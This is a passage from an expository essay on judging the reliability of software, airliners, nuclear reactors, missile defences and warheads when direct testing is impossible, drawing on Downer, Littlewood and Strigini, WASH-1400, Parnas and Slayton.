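Both readings can be partly right. Leaving out a number that nobody can support is honest, but it becomes misleading when someone treats a certificate of good practice as though it established that number. This mistake is easy to make because an inspector can verify that developers followed the rules, which gives the certificate rule-based credibility about the process but not about the failure rate. If a risk analysis of the whole aircraft assumes that each critical system fails less than once in a billion hours, and no one has shown this for the software, then no one has shown it for the aircraft either.

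In their retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini suggest that good practice is better treated as evidence that a program has no dangerous faults at all, because developers use it to avoid and remove faults. It provides little evidence of how often the program would fail if some remained. They would also now put more emphasis on how much confidence a claimed failure rate deserves, and treat that confidence as a probability too.

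Engineers can design the wider system so that it doesn't need near-perfect software. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that British nuclear guidelines did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A system that has to be more reliable than that needs a separate, simpler backup, which helps only to the extent that the software and the backup don't fail together.

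The reliability one can claim for software depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing someone will pay for. Readers have often taken figures such as one in 10,000 as a limit that Littlewood and Strigini had set on all software, but in 2011 the two wrote that "claiming that the same limits apply to all systems would be absurd." A reactor's shutdown program may in principle be a few lines of code, while air traffic control depends on vast networks of interacting programs. Littlewood and Strigini still thought their basic message valid, and noted that requirements had become harder to support. A proposed British reactor needed a protection system that failed no more than once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for Sizewell B.

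### How airliners came to be known to be safe

A system can still be extremely reliable even if tests could not have shown it beforehand. Airliners have turned out to be about as reliable as regulators' calculations implied. Downer, in *Rational Accidents*, treats this as a puzzle, because tests and models should not be good enough either to build such a machine or to verify its reliability. To go from 99.99 to 99.999 per cent reliability, engineers have to anticipate conditions ten times rarer, and each additional nine makes it more likely that they have missed something.

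Downer argues that, in practice, regulators look at how earlier aircraft performed and satisfy themselves that the changes will do no harm, even though they may present their assessment as a calculation from tests of the new aircraft. In effect, they estimate the new aircraft's failure rate from a reference class of its predecessors.

*Airplane Design for Reliability* (1963) describes a small-scale version of this method. To predict delays to the new Boeing 727, engineers sorted the delays from 82,187 departures of the older 707 and 720 by component, then compared each component with its 727 counterpart. They concluded that the 727 would have 0.43 times as many delays. Delays are common enough to count within months, but the industry needed decades of flying to do the same for crashes.

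The method works only if new aircraft closely resemble old ones. Manufacturers did not put electronic flight controls or composite materials into airliners until military aircraft had used them for decades, although both were expected to save a lot of fuel. Manufacturers may have been less cautious than this delay suggests. Downer himself cites research by Slayton and Graham Spinardi, who found that many aviation engineers saw composites as a radical innovation.

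Stable designs also allow the industry to learn from its failures, because a lesson about one kind of window or valve is useful only if later aircraft have something similar. Pressure tests of the de Havilland Comet did not reveal that its rectangular windows caused stress fractures at the corners. Investigators discovered this after crashes in the 1950s, and airliners have had oval windows ever since. A chapter in the National Academy of Engineering's *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) describes how airlines also report smaller problems, such as delays and mechanical trouble, to the manufacturer, which changes the design and issues bulletins for aircraft already in service.

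Concorde, a supersonic airliner, had much less of this experience to draw on, because it needed new wings, alloys and landing gear, and only 14 entered service. They made about 50,000 flights in 27 years, while Downer gives a figure of 232 million for the Boeing 737 over the same period. Concorde had no serious accident until one crashed outside Paris in 2000, and people remember it as very safe. But by the zero-failure calculation, even 50,000 flights without a crash could not have ruled out a rate of one crash in 17,000 flights. Downer concludes from the Paris crash that Concorde was an order of magnitude less reliable than ordinary airliners and that regulators should not have approved it. A single crash is weak evidence for so exact a comparison, though it would have been unlikely if the true rate had been one in a million flights.

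The same arithmetic limits what the 737's record can prove. Its flights last a few hours at most, so even 232 million of them total less than three billion hours. They are excellent evidence of how often 737s crash, but supporting a failure rate of one in a billion for a particular system requires pooling the records of many types of airliner and judging that their systems are alike.

Those judgements of similarity are a weak point. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, an essay on the panel that blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in January 2024, Downer argues that regulators cannot fully write the industry's good habits into law. They can demand more scrutiny for a new design than for a light modification, but they cannot define a light modification exactly. Much therefore depends on whether managers will give up a profitable innovation for a benefit they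 cannot quantify. The panel appeared to have been missing bolts, and Downer takes such a basic mistake as a sign that Boeing's culture has weakened. One incident cannot establish that, but the two earlier 737 MAX crashes also involved design failings he considers avoidable, and the aircraft was derived from one with decades of service.

Most other technologies that people must judge in advance lack this kind of support. Reactors are too few and too varied to build up a comparable record, and each serious accident does far more damage than the crashes from which aircraft designers learned. Missile defences have never been used against a real nuclear attack. The Space Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a vehicle before the *Challenger* disaster in 1986, but that record could rule out only loss rates above about one in eight flights. AI systems build up hours of use much faster than airliners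 did, but developers often replace them with substantially different ones, so a good record for one model is weaker evidence about the next.

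## Can a failure rate be calculated from the parts of a system?

When engineers cannot run a whole system long enough to see how often it fails, they can test its parts and use their failure rates to calculate the system's. For example, a pump that fails once in 1,000 starts is easy to study, even though nobody can watch a reactor for a million years. This method, called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), can estimate the chance of an accident even if one has never happened. Its best-known use is for nuclear reactors, and officials who quote a chance of meltdown, in which the fuel in a reactor's core melts, usually take it from a PRA.

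### Two pumps

Analysts use two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system depending on whether that system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one safety system and traces it back to the broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. Fault trees supply the probabilities for the branches of the event tree.

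Suppose that a cooling pipe bursts once in 100 years, and that either of two backup pumps can then keep the core from melting. Each pump fails once in 1,000 demands. If the pumps fail independently, the chance that both fail is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

Multiplying this by the chance of a burst pipe gives one melted core in 100 million years. If the containment building fails one time in ten, radioactivity escapes once in a billion years.

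Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that disables both, such as a flood in the pump room or a mechanic who fits the same wrong seal twice. Engineers call this common-cause failure, and here it disables both pumps once in 10,000 demands. The other failures, nine in 10,000 for each pump, coincide less than once in a million demands. The two pumps therefore fail together about once in 10,000 demands, and the core melts once in a million years instead of once in 100 million. A third identical pump would cut the chance of failure to one in a billion if the pumps were independent, but it would hardly help here, because the flood or the wrong seal would disable it too.

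The one tenth of failures that affect both pumps matters most in this calculation and is the hardest part to measure. By the zero-failure calculation used for software, about 3,000 clean starts are enough to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000 for a single pump. Ruling out a joint failure rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean starts of both pumps together, with floods and careless maintenance occurring as often as they would in real use.

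### Backups that fail together

*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) explains why multiplying failure rates appeals to regulators. In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann showed that a machine with duplicate parts could be more reliable than any of the parts. Engineers then realised that they could also use duplication to demonstrate reliability. A laboratory can show that a component fails once in 10,000 uses. If two such components fail independently, the pair fails once in 100 million uses, a rate engineers can calculate without running a test that long.

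Real backups are often less independent than this. In June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines. The industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. The crew restarted the engines after the aircraft dropped out of the cloud. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 after its guidance computer produced a number too large to handle and shut down, and the identical backup did the same a few milliseconds later. On a Lockheed airliner, the engines that failed were linked only by the maintenance crew, who had refitted the oil lines on all three engines without the rings that stop leaks.

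Extra parts can also add dangers. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of disaster is about 2.8 per cent. With four, it rises to about 3.9 per cent, because having twice as many engines that can explode outweighs the much lower chance of losing them all. Boeing has used the same reasoning, with much smaller probabilities, to argue that its 777 is safer with two engines than with four.

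The usual remedy is to design the backup differently, in the hope that it will have different weaknesses. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this for software in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification for a simplified missile-defence system, and Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million inputs. Most of the programs were very reliable, but several failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

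Separately written programs can fail on the same input even if the programmers never meet, because some parts of a problem are harder than others. Suppose that one input in 1,000 is tricky and that each program has an even chance of mishandling it. Each program then fails on one input in 2,000. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in four million, but they actually fail together on one in 4,000. Downer concludes from experiments of this kind that differently designed backups are safer than identical ones, though less safe than multiplying their failure rates would imply. Calculating the benefit still requires knowing how often the backups fail together.

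### Why the regulator wanted a number

Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes the agency's long search for a number that would reassure people. In 1957 a study for the AEC estimated that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. The agency polled experts and put the chance of such an accident at about one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that no one would ever know the exact figure. An update in the 1960s raised the worst case to perhaps 45,000 deaths because reactors had become larger.

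The AEC tried to put these deaths in context by estimating how likely they were. One contractor concluded from the little operating data available that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of operation, which would still allow two a year among 1,000 reactors. Another estimate, which mixed judgement with failure data, ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 million billion. The agency's staff considered the estimates useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

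Until 1966, engineers relied on the containment building to hold whatever a melted core released. That year they realised that the molten core of a large reactor might break through it. Alvin Weinberg, who ran the Oak Ridge laboratory at the time, recalled that they could no longer call a disaster impossible and had to argue that it was very improbable. But they had no agreed way to calculate the probability. When regulators asked how often a reactor would fail to shut down in an emergency, General Electric said less than once in 400 trillion. The AEC's staff thought once in 1,000, and their adviser Stephen Hanauer called the company's figure "nonsense".

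Outsiders were also losing patience with the agency. A senator asked for the unpublished update, and a court ordered the AEC to consider a wider range of hazards. The new Environmental Protection Agency wanted the AEC to justify leaving the worst accidents out of its environmental statements. Porter would expect officials in this situation to turn to calculation. In March 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct a study of accident probabilities. Hanauer, who interviewed him, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

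### The Reactor Safety Study

Sixty people worked on the project for three years, at a cost of about four million dollars. Congress abolished the AEC before they finished, so its successor as regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published the result as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often known by its report number, WASH-1400. The team used event trees to define thousands of ways an accident might unfold in the two types of water-cooled reactor then common in the United States. They used data on pumps, pipes and valves, and estimates of how often operators and maintenance workers make mistakes, to calculate the chance that each safety system would fail. To estimate the harm, they combined the possible releases of radioactivity with weather records and census figures, which gave 140,000 cases.

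The Reactor Safety Study estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 years of a reactor's operation. The NRC expected about 100 reactors to be running by about 1980, which meant a one-in-200 chance each year that one of them would melt. At the time of the study, commercial reactors of these types had run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt. That record could rule out only rates above about one melt in 67 reactor-years, a limit about 300 times higher than the estimate. Support for the lower rate had to come from the study's fault and event trees and its data on parts.

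The AEC had hoped for reassurance but did not simply get the number it wanted. In May 1973, before doing much work on fault trees, Rasmussen gave the commissioners a rough figure of one in a million for a melt with serious effects on health, and they let him go ahead. The 1974 draft put the overall chance of a melt at one in 17,000. Wellock treats this as a shock to people who had long taken one in a million for granted, but the two figures are not for quite the same event, because the team expected most melts to kill nobody. The final version put the chance of an accident with ten or more early deaths at one in three million. The causes were a clearer surprise, because designers had concentrated on a few dramatic accidents, such as the rupture of a large pipe, while most of the calculated risk came from small leaks, human error and common-cause failures.

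The public mostly learned about the study from its executive summary, which compared reactors with more familiar dangers. James Ramey, an AEC commissioner, had asked for such comparisons and saw their value for public relations. According to the summary, 100 reactors were about as likely to cause an accident that killed 1,000 or more people as a meteor was to strike an American population centre and kill 1,000. It put the chance of someone living near a reactor dying in an accident there at one in five billion a year.

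The graphs compared the recorded frequency of air crashes with a frequency of reactor disasters calculated from the trees. They gave an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction for the reactor probabilities. They counted only deaths soon after an accident, because comparable data on the long-term effects of other disasters did not exist. Later cancers appeared only in a separate table in the summary, which gave an estimate of 170 a year after a one-in-a-million accident, mostly over a few decades.

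### The Lewis review

After Congressman Morris Udall complained about the study's summary, the NRC asked seven specialists with differing views on nuclear safety, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the combination of event trees and fault trees sound and recommended that the NRC use it more. They called the study a great advance on earlier attempts. But they were certain that it greatly understated the uncertainties, by an amount they couldn't determine.

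The reviewers found that Rasmussen's team had handled common-cause failures poorly, and they did not believe that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little risk as the team claimed. These faults would make the estimated chance of a melt too low. But the team had also given operators no credit for improvising during an accident and had often borrowed regulators' cautious assumptions, both of which would make the estimate too high. The reviewers could not work out which errors were larger, so they could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low.

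The reviewers also complained of sparse data and wrong statistical methods, and found it very difficult to follow any calculation through the report. This matters because rule-based credibility depends on outsiders being able to repeat the work. The group also pointed out that no tree can ever be complete, so analysts need to show that whatever they have left out is small. In a dissenting note, one member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that meltdowns are much rarer than experience alone can establish.

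In *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Robert MacNeil asked Lewis whether the findings might be right even though there was no way to measure whether they were. "That's exactly right," Lewis answered.

The NRC accepted the criticisms. In January 1979 its chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement in which the commission withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable. In 1975 the commission had praised the same work as "soundly based and impressive". NRC staff had also searched their files for uses of the study. They reported many mentions but only a few cases in which it had played a substantive part in licensing, in a survey that the NRC lawyer Stephen Lewis (1979) sent to a licensing appeal board.

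The nuclear industry thought the estimates were probably too pessimistic. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a report for the industry's Electric Power Research Institute, concluded that the study's results were most likely too high by a factor of 12, and at worst too low by a factor of less than four. For core melts, these factors would make the best estimate one in 240,000 reactor-years and the worst case about one in 5,000. In a review of the 1974 draft, the regulator's staff had also found the accident probabilities generally too high. But the industry's report agreed with Lewis that the study understated the uncertainty, and concluded that the study's error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13.

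### Meltdowns so far

Two months after the NRC's statement, a small leak of coolant and mistakes by operators led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded in 1986, and three cores melted at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the five melted cores amount to one per 4,000 reactor-years. Counting Fukushima as one accident gives three accidents, or about one per 6,700 reactor-years.

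To compare this record with an estimate, multiply the estimated rate by 20,000 to get the expected number of accidents, m. If accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance of three or more is

1 − e^(−m)(1 + m + m²/2).

| Estimate | Accidents per reactor-year | Expected in 20,000 reactor-years | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry reply, worst case | 1 in 5,000 | 4 | 76 per cent |
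| Reactor Safety Study | 1 in 20,000 | 1 | 8 per cent |
| Figure often cited before 2011 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 0.1 per cent |
| Industry reply, best estimate | 1 in 240,000 | 0.08 | 0.01 per cent |

The estimate that the NRC disowned fits the record better than the industry's correction does. Three accidents are somewhat more than we would expect from that estimate, but the difference could be bad luck. Bad luck is a much less plausible explanation for the gap between the record and the figure of one in 100,000, which, according to Downer, framed much of the discussion of nuclear power before Fukushima.

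People dispute this comparison partly because Rasmussen's team studied American reactors, and Chernobyl had a very different design. It is reasonable to leave Chernobyl out if one also leaves out the years that other reactors of its type ran without an accident. The United States alone has had one melt in more than 4,000 reactor-years. If the true rate were one in 20,000 reactor-years, there would have been about a one-in-five chance of at least one melt by now, so the American record is weak evidence either way.

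Three accidents are also too few to fix a rate precisely, since they are consistent with anything from about one in 2,300 to one in 32,000. The count also depends on which plants are included. Some lists include early and experimental ones such as Fermi 1 near Detroit, where some of the fuel melted in 1966. The record also mixes old reactors with new ones, so the average over 70 years may be too high for a plant that opens today. The study's summary warned against applying its rate to the year 2000 because later reactors would probably be safer.

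Another difficulty is that the record includes melts from every cause, while a calculation includes only the causes that analysts considered. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a group critical of the industry, objects that plant risk assessments assume sound designs, no damage from ageing and no violations of safety rules, although plants report more than a thousand violations a year. Fukushima is not a fair test of a calculation that left out tsunamis, but such a calculation is also too narrow for someone deciding whether to live near a reactor, who wants to know the chance of a melt from any cause.

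In NUREG-1150, a later study of five American plants, the NRC itself advised readers to view estimates below one in 100,000 per reactor-year with caution. Manufacturers have nevertheless given lower estimates. The French company Areva, for example, told a British regulator that a core-damage accident in its new EPR reactor would happen once in 1.6 million years. Ruling out a higher rate from experience alone would take nearly five million reactor-years without such an accident.

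### How the estimates survived Fukushima

Downer asks why officials kept trusting such calculations after 2011. He finds four ways that governments, nuclear experts and journalists separated the disaster from the assessments in their statements.

Some people denied that the assessment had failed, because the earthquake and wave were larger than the plant's designers had allowed for in what is known as the design basis. The American Nuclear Society suggested that one could consider the plant's performance a success, given the scale of the disaster. Downer answers that this may excuse the engineers who built to the design basis, but choosing the design basis is part of assessing the risk. If the assessors expect too small a wave, they will underestimate the chance of a meltdown.

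General Electric had designed the Fukushima reactors in the United States, where 23 plants still used the same model, and regulators had periodically reassessed the design and declared it safe. Others still treated the accident as an exception, the result of an old design and a lax Japanese regulator. Downer notes that people made similar arguments about earlier accidents. In 1983 the head of safety at the International Atomic Energy Agency wrote that an accident like Three Mile Island was practically impossible in the type of reactor used at Chernobyl. After 1986, Western officials called Chernobyl a Soviet accident rather than a nuclear one.

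The evidence was better for the complaint that people had broken the rules, since the plant's operator had covered up safety breaches for years. Downer accepts that misconduct probably contributed. But he replies that people in every large organisation sometimes break rules, and that even willing workers must interpret rules that cannot cover every emergency. An assessment that leaves this out does not describe a real plant. Such lapses may add little to the risk in a system that fails once a year, but they can account for most of it in one that is supposed to fail once in 100,000 years.

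Finally, regulators said they had found the mistakes and were correcting them. Downer agrees that assessments improve in this way but points out that no one can tell how many mistakes remain. Airliners became safe through this kind of correction, but reactor designers have far less experience to learn from. A corrected estimate of one in 100,000 is also no easier to check than the original.

Each of these replies can be reasonable in a particular case. But someone who always accepts one of them can excuse any accident, and then no record could ever count against the estimates. Downer's conclusion may go too far in the other direction. He allows that Fukushima's calculations could in theory have been right, but says that Japan would then have been incredibly unlucky. That is a fair objection to a claim of one in 100,000, but a much weaker one to the 1975 estimate of one in 20,000. His point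 about margins of error is better. Analysts widen their margins to cover the uncertainties they know about, but when an accident happens in a way nobody foresaw, the estimate can be wrong by orders of magnitude.

### Ranking and comparing

The 1975 study was most useful for showing where reactors were weak. In September 1978, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect the study's finding that small leaks and human error were important sources of risk. Both contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island six months later. One accident is not much evidence, but the analysts had identified these weaknesses when most designers were worrying about breaks in larger pipes. According to *The Reactor Safety Study*, the NRC's short history by Wellock, commissions that investigated the accident called for more risk assessment. By 1982 the NRC's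 chairman considered it important for reviewing new designs and deciding what to inspect.

The two pumps help explain why a ranking can be sound when the total is not. If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, both pumps fail about once in 10,000 demands; if a hundredth do, both fail about once in 90,000. An engineer who doesn't know which share is right cannot state the risk to within a factor of nine. But she can still tell that removing the shared cause, perhaps by moving one pump to another room, is better than adding a third identical pump, because in both cases the first cuts the risk by at least nine-tenths and the second by at most a tenth.

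Comparisons between designs work for a similar reason. If two plants use the same valves, an error in the valves' failure rate affects both estimates and largely cancels out. The error won't cancel if one design is familiar and the other depends on untried equipment. In January 1979 the NRC told its staff they could use the method to compare accidents or features similar enough that gaps in the data would not spoil the comparison. They could not use it to estimate the absolute failure probability of a safety system unless they had adequate data and could either quantify the uncertainty or support a conservative analysis.

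A ranking can still leave out the most important item. By the time of NUREG-1150, analysts had learned that the seals on a reactor's coolant pumps could fail and let water escape, a danger they had recognised less well in 1975. Plants had been running with those seals all along, but engineers who set priorities from the earlier trees had little reason to rank the seals highly.

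## When can theory and simulation stand in for the missing test?

Reactor analysts can at least test real pumps and valves, but most of the parts needed for a defence against nuclear missiles did not exist in March 1983, when President Reagan asked American scientists to make the missiles "impotent and obsolete". His programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) or "Star Wars", aimed to detect a Soviet attack and destroy the missiles and warheads in flight, partly with weapons in orbit. Nobody could test the system against a real Soviet attack in advance, so experts had to judge it from theory.

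The United States stopped test explosions of nuclear weapons in 1992, and its laboratories turned to computer simulation to judge whether ageing warheads would still work. Simulation is a much better substitute for the missing test here than it was for the Strategic Defense Initiative, although both cases depend on experts' judgement.

### Calculating an ideal defence

Rebecca Slayton argues in *Disciplining Technopolitics* that experts gained authority in the Star Wars debate through "disciplined projections", predictions that follow from the accepted mathematical rules of a scientific discipline. Physicists applied such rules to idealised systems.

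For example, the Eastport Study Group, which advised the SDI office, assumed in its *Summer Study 1985* (1985) that an orbiting weapon has a useful range of about 2,000 kilometres. A circle of that radius covers about 12 million of the Earth's 510 million square kilometres, so it takes at least 40 weapon platforms to keep one within range of every point on the surface. If the defender needs ten platforms over the Soviet missile fields at once, at least 400 must be in orbit, because the rest will be elsewhere. Anyone who accepts the range has to accept this result, whatever they think of the President's policy.

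In *Speaking as scientists*, Slayton finds that the physicists reached a measure of consensus around natural laws. They still disagreed about the programme. According to Time's *A panel shoots down Star Wars*, two scientific commissions working for the Pentagon had endorsed the idea within a year of Reagan's speech, and a panel of the Union of Concerned Scientists then rejected it.

The platform calculation assumes that every weapon carries out its computer's commands and that those commands are correct. If a defence would need more platforms than anyone could launch even under these assumptions, better software cannot make it feasible. But a defence that looks feasible under them could still fail because of bad software, so calculations of this kind are better for ruling a defence out than for showing that it would work.

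In Slayton's account, computer experts studied complex systems that contained faults, and they appealed to common sense to make their case. *No Silver Bullet*, Frederick Brooks's essay on why software is hard to build, suggests why they had no equivalent of the physicists' calculation. Physicists have made progress for three centuries with simplified models because the details they left out were not essential to what they were studying. In software the details are essential, so an idealised program tells us little about how the real one will behave. The physicists thus had greater authority partly because their subject suited mathematics, and this authority did not mean that they had better evidence about whether the whole defence would work.

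### Six premises about the software

The computer scientist David Parnas had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft when he joined the SDI office's computing panel. He resigned in June 1985. Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, argued that nobody could trust the software that would track the targets and direct the weapons. He started from six features of the task:

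1. The enemy decides what the targets and decoys are like. Programmers must assume something about them, and the enemy can change them on the day of the attack.
2. An attack would disable an unpredictable part of the network of computers, sensors and weapons. Parnas had seen software cope with broken parts only when engineers could predict the likely breakdowns, when these were rare and independent, and when the system had spare capacity and could miss a deadline.
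3. Nobody can test the system in realistic conditions. Even a minor change to a military aircraft's software calls for ground tests and then flights that imitate combat, and faults still appear in battle.
4. The war would be too short for repairs. Programmers had left debugging notes on the walls of army trucks in Vietnam, and Parnas believed that software became reliable only through such work in the field.
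5. The computers must finish their calculations by fixed deadlines, but the amount of work depends on the attack. Programmers normally plan for the worst case, and here they cannot say what it is.
6. The software would be larger than any yet attempted, and it would have to connect many sensors and weapons whose own software kept changing.

He concluded that people could never believe "with any confidence" that they had succeeded. The software might still work the first time, but he claimed that nobody would have good reason to expect it to.

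Much of the support for this argument is Parnas's own experience. He cites no survey for his claim that no large software system had ever gone into service without extensive realistic testing, and he says he is "not a modest man" about his understanding of the field. But one can accept the first, third and fourth premises, which matter most, without relying on his credentials, because they follow from what a surprise nuclear attack would be like. Bowyer (2002), in *"Star Wars" Revisited*, a guide to teaching the controversy, notes that Parnas said in a 1985 debate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that his argument did not depend on the size of the software. Bowyer thinks the first premise captures most of the argument, because nobody can know whether they have written the right program without knowing what the software must do.

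### The replies

John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, objected in a 1985 note, *Computing for SDI*, that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs. That may be true, but a proof shows only that a program meets its written specification. Parnas had pointed out that nobody had a specification for this system, and that any specification somebody wrote might be wrong. The proofs he had seen were also for programs of well under 500 lines.

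In another draft, McCarthy noted that programming errors had caused far fewer spaceflight failures than hardware had. He inferred that there was plenty of room to solve SDI's software problems with extra money and time, and added that somebody should do a proper survey. This is a sensible use of a reference class, but spacecraft have no enemy trying to defeat them. When Danny Cohen, the chairman of the SDI panel, mentioned the Space Shuttle at the MIT debate, Parnas replied that NASA can postpone a launch, but a president cannot ask the Soviet Union to postpone a war.

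The panel, which called itself the Eastport Study Group, agreed that software had strict limits, but concluded that suitable software could be within reach in several years if engineers designed the rest of the defence around it. It favoured weapon stations that would need little coordination with one another, because the software would be simpler and engineers could test small parts of the system to infer how all of it would perform. Charles Seitz, a member of the panel, defended a similar design at MIT.

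Bowyer, admitting some simplification, describes the exchange as Parnas saying "We can't test it" and Seitz replying "We can build it". This is a little unfair to the panel, whose proposal was partly about testing. But inferring how hundreds of stations would perform from tests of a few requires their failures to be largely independent. That assumption can easily be wrong, as with backup pumps in a reactor. If all the stations run the same program, a decoy that fools one may fool every other station that sees it. The tests would also rely on the testers' idea of what a Soviet decoy would be like.

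The two sides were also partly answering different questions. Parnas judged the software against Reagan's promise to make nuclear missiles obsolete, a very demanding standard, since a defence that stopped 99 per cent of 1,000 warheads would still let about ten through. The panel did not expect early versions to be nearly perfect, and thought they would be useful if they made Soviet planners less sure that an attack would succeed. A defence that nobody can trust might do that, because the attacker can't be certain it will fail. This is a reason to build the defence, but it doesn't support an estimate of how many warheads would get through.

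Parnas and Seitz both sat on the advisory panel for a later study for Congress, the Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988). The office concluded that producing dependable software would be "a formidable challenge" because realistic testing was so difficult. In *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that supported the programme, describes the office as having found a significant probability of catastrophic software failure and rejects that finding.

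### Arbitrary complexity

Parnas's sixth premise concerns the kind of complexity software has as well as its size. Brooks writes that physicists also face great complexity, but they believe unifying principles lie beneath it. Programmers can't count on such principles, because much of the complexity they face is "arbitrary complexity" from the other systems and human institutions a program has to fit. These differ from one another only because different people designed them, and redesigning the software alone cannot remove the differences.

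Slayton gives an example in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses*. In 2007, six American F-22 fighters flying from Hawaii towards Japan crossed the International Date Line for the first time, and their computers crashed. The pilots lost navigation, fuel readings and much of their communications, and got home by following their refuelling tankers. The date line is a human convention with no physical effect on an aircraft, so a physicist's model of the F-22 would have had no reason to include it. Programmers fixed the fault within 48 hours, but a long-range missile attack would be over in a fraction of that time.

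Missile defence software has to fit many conventions of this sort. It combines data from the radars, satellites and command posts of several countries, each with its own equipment and procedures, and its requirements change with alliances and threats. Cimbala (2014), reviewing Slayton's book *Arguments That Count*, reports her view that missile defence now looks more promising as a physical system than it did in the Cold War, because there are fewer missiles to stop. She thinks it looks harder as an information system, because the threats are more varied and come from more regions.

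Software can be trustworthy despite arbitrary complexity. Airliner software has to follow rules that people invented, but its designers can write most of them down, the rules change slowly, and the aircraft then spends years flying in similar conditions, which brings faults to light. A missile defence has to follow such rules and also cope with an enemy who will not disclose its choices.

### Patriot on the range and in war

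Patriot, an American system for shooting down aircraft and short-range missiles, is a partial check on these arguments because soldiers used it in a war soon after testing it against missiles. It had hit all six targets on the test range, but by the zero-failure calculation used for software, six successes in six attempts rule out only success rates below about 61 per cent.

In the 1991 Gulf War, crews in Saudi Arabia and Israel fired Patriots at Iraqi Scud missiles. Slayton, drawing on George Lewis and Theodore Postol's analysis of video recordings, reports that at least 28 of 29 attempts missed. If Patriot's true success rate in the war had been 61 per cent, the chance of so few hits would have been less than one in a billion. So if the critics counted correctly, the small number of tests cannot explain the gap, and the tests must have differed from the war in some important way.

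Test targets had followed a predictable path, but the Scuds broke up as they re-entered the atmosphere and spiralled down. Patriot's designers had also expected crews to run it for a few hours at a stretch, but in the Gulf they left it on for days, and a small timing error in the software kept growing. On 25 February 1991 a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for about 100 hours, and its clock was off by roughly a third of a second. In that time a Scud travels more than half a kilometre. The battery missed a Scud that hit an army barracks and killed 28 Americans, the day before corrected software reached Dhahran.

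The Army gave a far more favourable account of the war. It first claimed success rates of about 80 per cent in Saudi Arabia and 50 per cent in Israel, then lowered them in 1992 to about 70 and 40 per cent. It also analysed video recordings, and Lewis and Postol published a critique of that analysis. The Army's figure for Saudi Arabia is compatible with the six tests. If the critics' count is right, the tests were almost worthless as a guide to the war. Even direct evidence from combat depends on someone recognising a success, which is hard when a missile is already falling apart as the interceptor reaches it.

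Even by the Army's figures, between three and six in ten Scuds escaped interception, a rate that would be disastrous if the missiles carried nuclear warheads. The failure at Dhahran was a clear example of what Parnas feared, a fault that appeared only in real use and that programmers could not fix in time.

A more advanced Patriot seems to have done better in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the Army reported that it had stopped all nine missiles heading for places it was defending. But it also shot down a British and an American jet, killing three airmen. According to Slayton, a Pentagon task force found that operators had learned to trust largely automatic software that could not reliably distinguish friend from foe. The improvement against missiles fits Parnas's view that military software becomes reliable through use and repair, but a country that suffers a full nuclear attack is unlikely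 to get the chance to repair its software before a second one.

Patriot was a much smaller system than SDI, and its Scud targets were not nuclear. But the war was in one respect an easier test than SDI would have faced, because the Iraqis do not seem to have planned the Scuds' corkscrew motion. Soviet designers would have had years to devise something harder to intercept. Tests on the range can also be easier than they look. In another review of Slayton's book, *The problem of missile defence*, Webber (2014) says Slayton found that many were biased in the defender's favour, some of them using decoys that were much too large. Slayton adds that crews in these tests know to within several hours when the target will come.

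### Certifying warheads without explosions

Before 1992, American weapons laboratories had direct evidence from underground explosions. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains in *Nuclear Weapons* that confidence in the weapons relied heavily on designers with long experience of successful tests, and that new designers learned through testing. Once testing stopped, the laboratories needed another way to decide each year whether the weapons were still safe and reliable.

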